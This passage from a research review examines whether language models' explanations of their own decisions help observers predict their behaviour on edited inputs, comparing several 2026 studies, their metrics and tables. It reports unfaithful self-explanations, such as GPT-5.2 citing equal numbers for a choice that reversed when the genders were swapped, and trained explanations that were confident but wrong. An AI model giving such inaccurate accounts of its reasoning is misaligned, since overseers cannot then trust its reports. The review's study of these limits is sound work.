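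Some of the explanations behind these averages were very misleading. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were followed by wrong predictions from all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

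### Whether a model knows its own reasons

An explanation might help only because it contains useful information about the case, which any competent model could supply. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell in every family, by between 1.7 points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 points for GPT-5. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. Gemma 3 does not write out its reasoning before answering, so its advantage cannot come from access to a written record of that reasoning.

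Most of the benefit did not depend on this knowledge. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, which is almost nine tenths as much. The remaining advantage does not necessarily mean that a model observes its own decision process. A model that generally treats chest pain as the most important symptom may use that belief both to reach a verdict and to write an explanation, without any record of how it reached the verdict.

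Mayne and colleagues present NSG as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related cases. But an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. If one clinic always marks lesions with ink, the explanation "the photograph comes from that clinic" may help an observer predict a classifier's verdicts very well, even though the classifier responds only to the ink. The explanation would fail on an unmarked photograph from the same clinic, so the test can detect the error only if its changed inputs vary the ink separately from the clinic.

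### Comparing heatmap-like evidence with written reasoning

Because the test needs only predictions, researchers can use it to compare very different explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this with three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They estimated which sentences and words had influenced each answer and turned the result into a plain statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, or to explain the answer afterwards. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

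The table gives the gain in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, averaged over the three models:

| Explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence, with its most influential words | 8.6 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by an LLM | 2.1 |
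| Most influential words alone | −0.3 |

Fluent wording did not make an explanation more useful. Individual words barely helped, probably because they lacked context. Adding the influential words to a sentence reduced the gain, which is harder to explain because it removes no information. The predictor may have been sensitive to how the evidence was presented as well as to what it contained.

Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may also come from information about the passage rather than about how the model makes decisions. When two questions are about the same passage, reasoning about the first can partly answer the second. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The earlier reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

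Much of the benefit also did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B raised exact matches by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers, and by 18.2 points on average when GPT-5-mini predicted the other two models' answers. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that a model's own explanation helped more, but that another model's provided most of the gain.

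### Explanations that mislead good predictors

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for behaviour found mostly in real conversations. An AI agent looked for unexpected answers, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30.

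Predictors read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid unclear cases, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

Karvonen and colleagues then added explanations by the models themselves, Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model. These didn't help any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. They next trained the two models to give explanations like those the agent had produced. The new explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate.

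Tools that read activations did not help either. Opus 4.8 predicted Gemma-3-27B's behaviour with an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' texts often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered. This supports Bazzani and Mossing's suspicion that such texts may reveal little about what a model would have done otherwise.

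Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. They trained two models on the same data about the behaviour of one of them, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. This is a reason not to assume that the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found will appear in other tasks. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Mayne and colleagues compared written explanations by models that had received no such training.

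### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in almost every part of the test:

| Study | Task | Changed input | Predictor | Gain in accuracy from self-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, people | Yes-or-no questions | Edited or related question | 28 volunteers | 0.02 |
| Hong and Roth, LLM judges | Yes-or-no questions | Edited or related question | Two LLMs | About 0.15 and 0.30 |
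| Mayne and colleagues | Verdicts on short records | Mostly real records with one or two differences | Five LLMs | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hong and Roth, passages | Questions about a passage | Another question about it | GPT-5-mini | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Unexpected behaviour in conversations | Edited prompt | Five LLMs | None without training |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A patient's record contains only a few facts, so an explanation can identify the ones that mattered, whereas a long conversation contains many possible causes. The agent had also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so the obvious reason was less likely to be the right one. If a model gives the obvious reason anyway, its explanation adds no information for a predictor that had already considered it.

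The choice of changed inputs also affects how hard prediction is. In the study of conversations, the agent had selected even the edits that had no effect as worth testing, so a predictor could not easily dismiss them. With easier edits, a rough idea of the cause might have been enough.

A predictor's strength affects how much an explanation can help or hurt its predictions. Suppose a weak judge improves from 0.40 to 0.70 and a strong one from 0.70 to 0.85. The strong judge's gain is half as large, but both have an NSG of 0.50. A difference like the one between Hong and Roth's two judges could therefore be due entirely to how much room each judge had to improve.

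Limited room for improvement cannot explain why some explanations made strong predictors worse. The predictors may have relied on them too much. If explanations point to the right prediction 65% of the time, a predictor that always follows them will also be right 65% of the time. This is an improvement if it was right 55% of the time on its own, but a decline if it was right 80% of the time. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the strongest available. Giving the same explanations of patient records to stronger predictors would show whether the gain persists.

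### What the gain can miss

An explanation can contain useful information and still produce a gain of zero, because the predictor may have ignored it or already worked out the same thing. Researchers can check whether the explanation changed any predictions. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, the activation tools changed between 8% and 16% of predictions, but the improvements and new mistakes roughly cancelled out.

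LLM predictors are also an uncertain substitute for people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared trained programs with people, including Hase and Bansal's participants, to check that the programs did better with the explanations that helped people. This is the right kind of check, but a match on one task may not carry over to another. In Hong and Roth's study, the LLM judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. An LLM may be able to predict another LLM from how it would answer the same question, which a person cannot do. Explanations could then be more useful to people than to the LLM, or they could mostly make people overconfident, as happened with the 28 volunteers.

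Testing whether explanations help predict a model's answers to changed inputs is a way to find out which explanations deserve trust when nobody can run the relevant experiment. The predictions themselves are not very useful, because anyone with access to the model can run those inputs. The test is weakest for rare failures, where trust in an explanation may matter most. If a model fails on one input in 1,000, a sample of 7,000 will contain about seven failures, and a predictor that misses all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues excluded behaviour that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses, because measuring it reliably would take more samples.

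Tests that make small changes to ordinary inputs can miss such failures completely. Someone could learn to predict a melanoma classifier's output almost perfectly on photographs of unmarked skin and still not expect it to classify a harmless mole as melanoma when there is ink beside it. Researchers can add a suspected trigger to some of the changed inputs and report accuracy on those separately, but this only works for triggers they have thought of.
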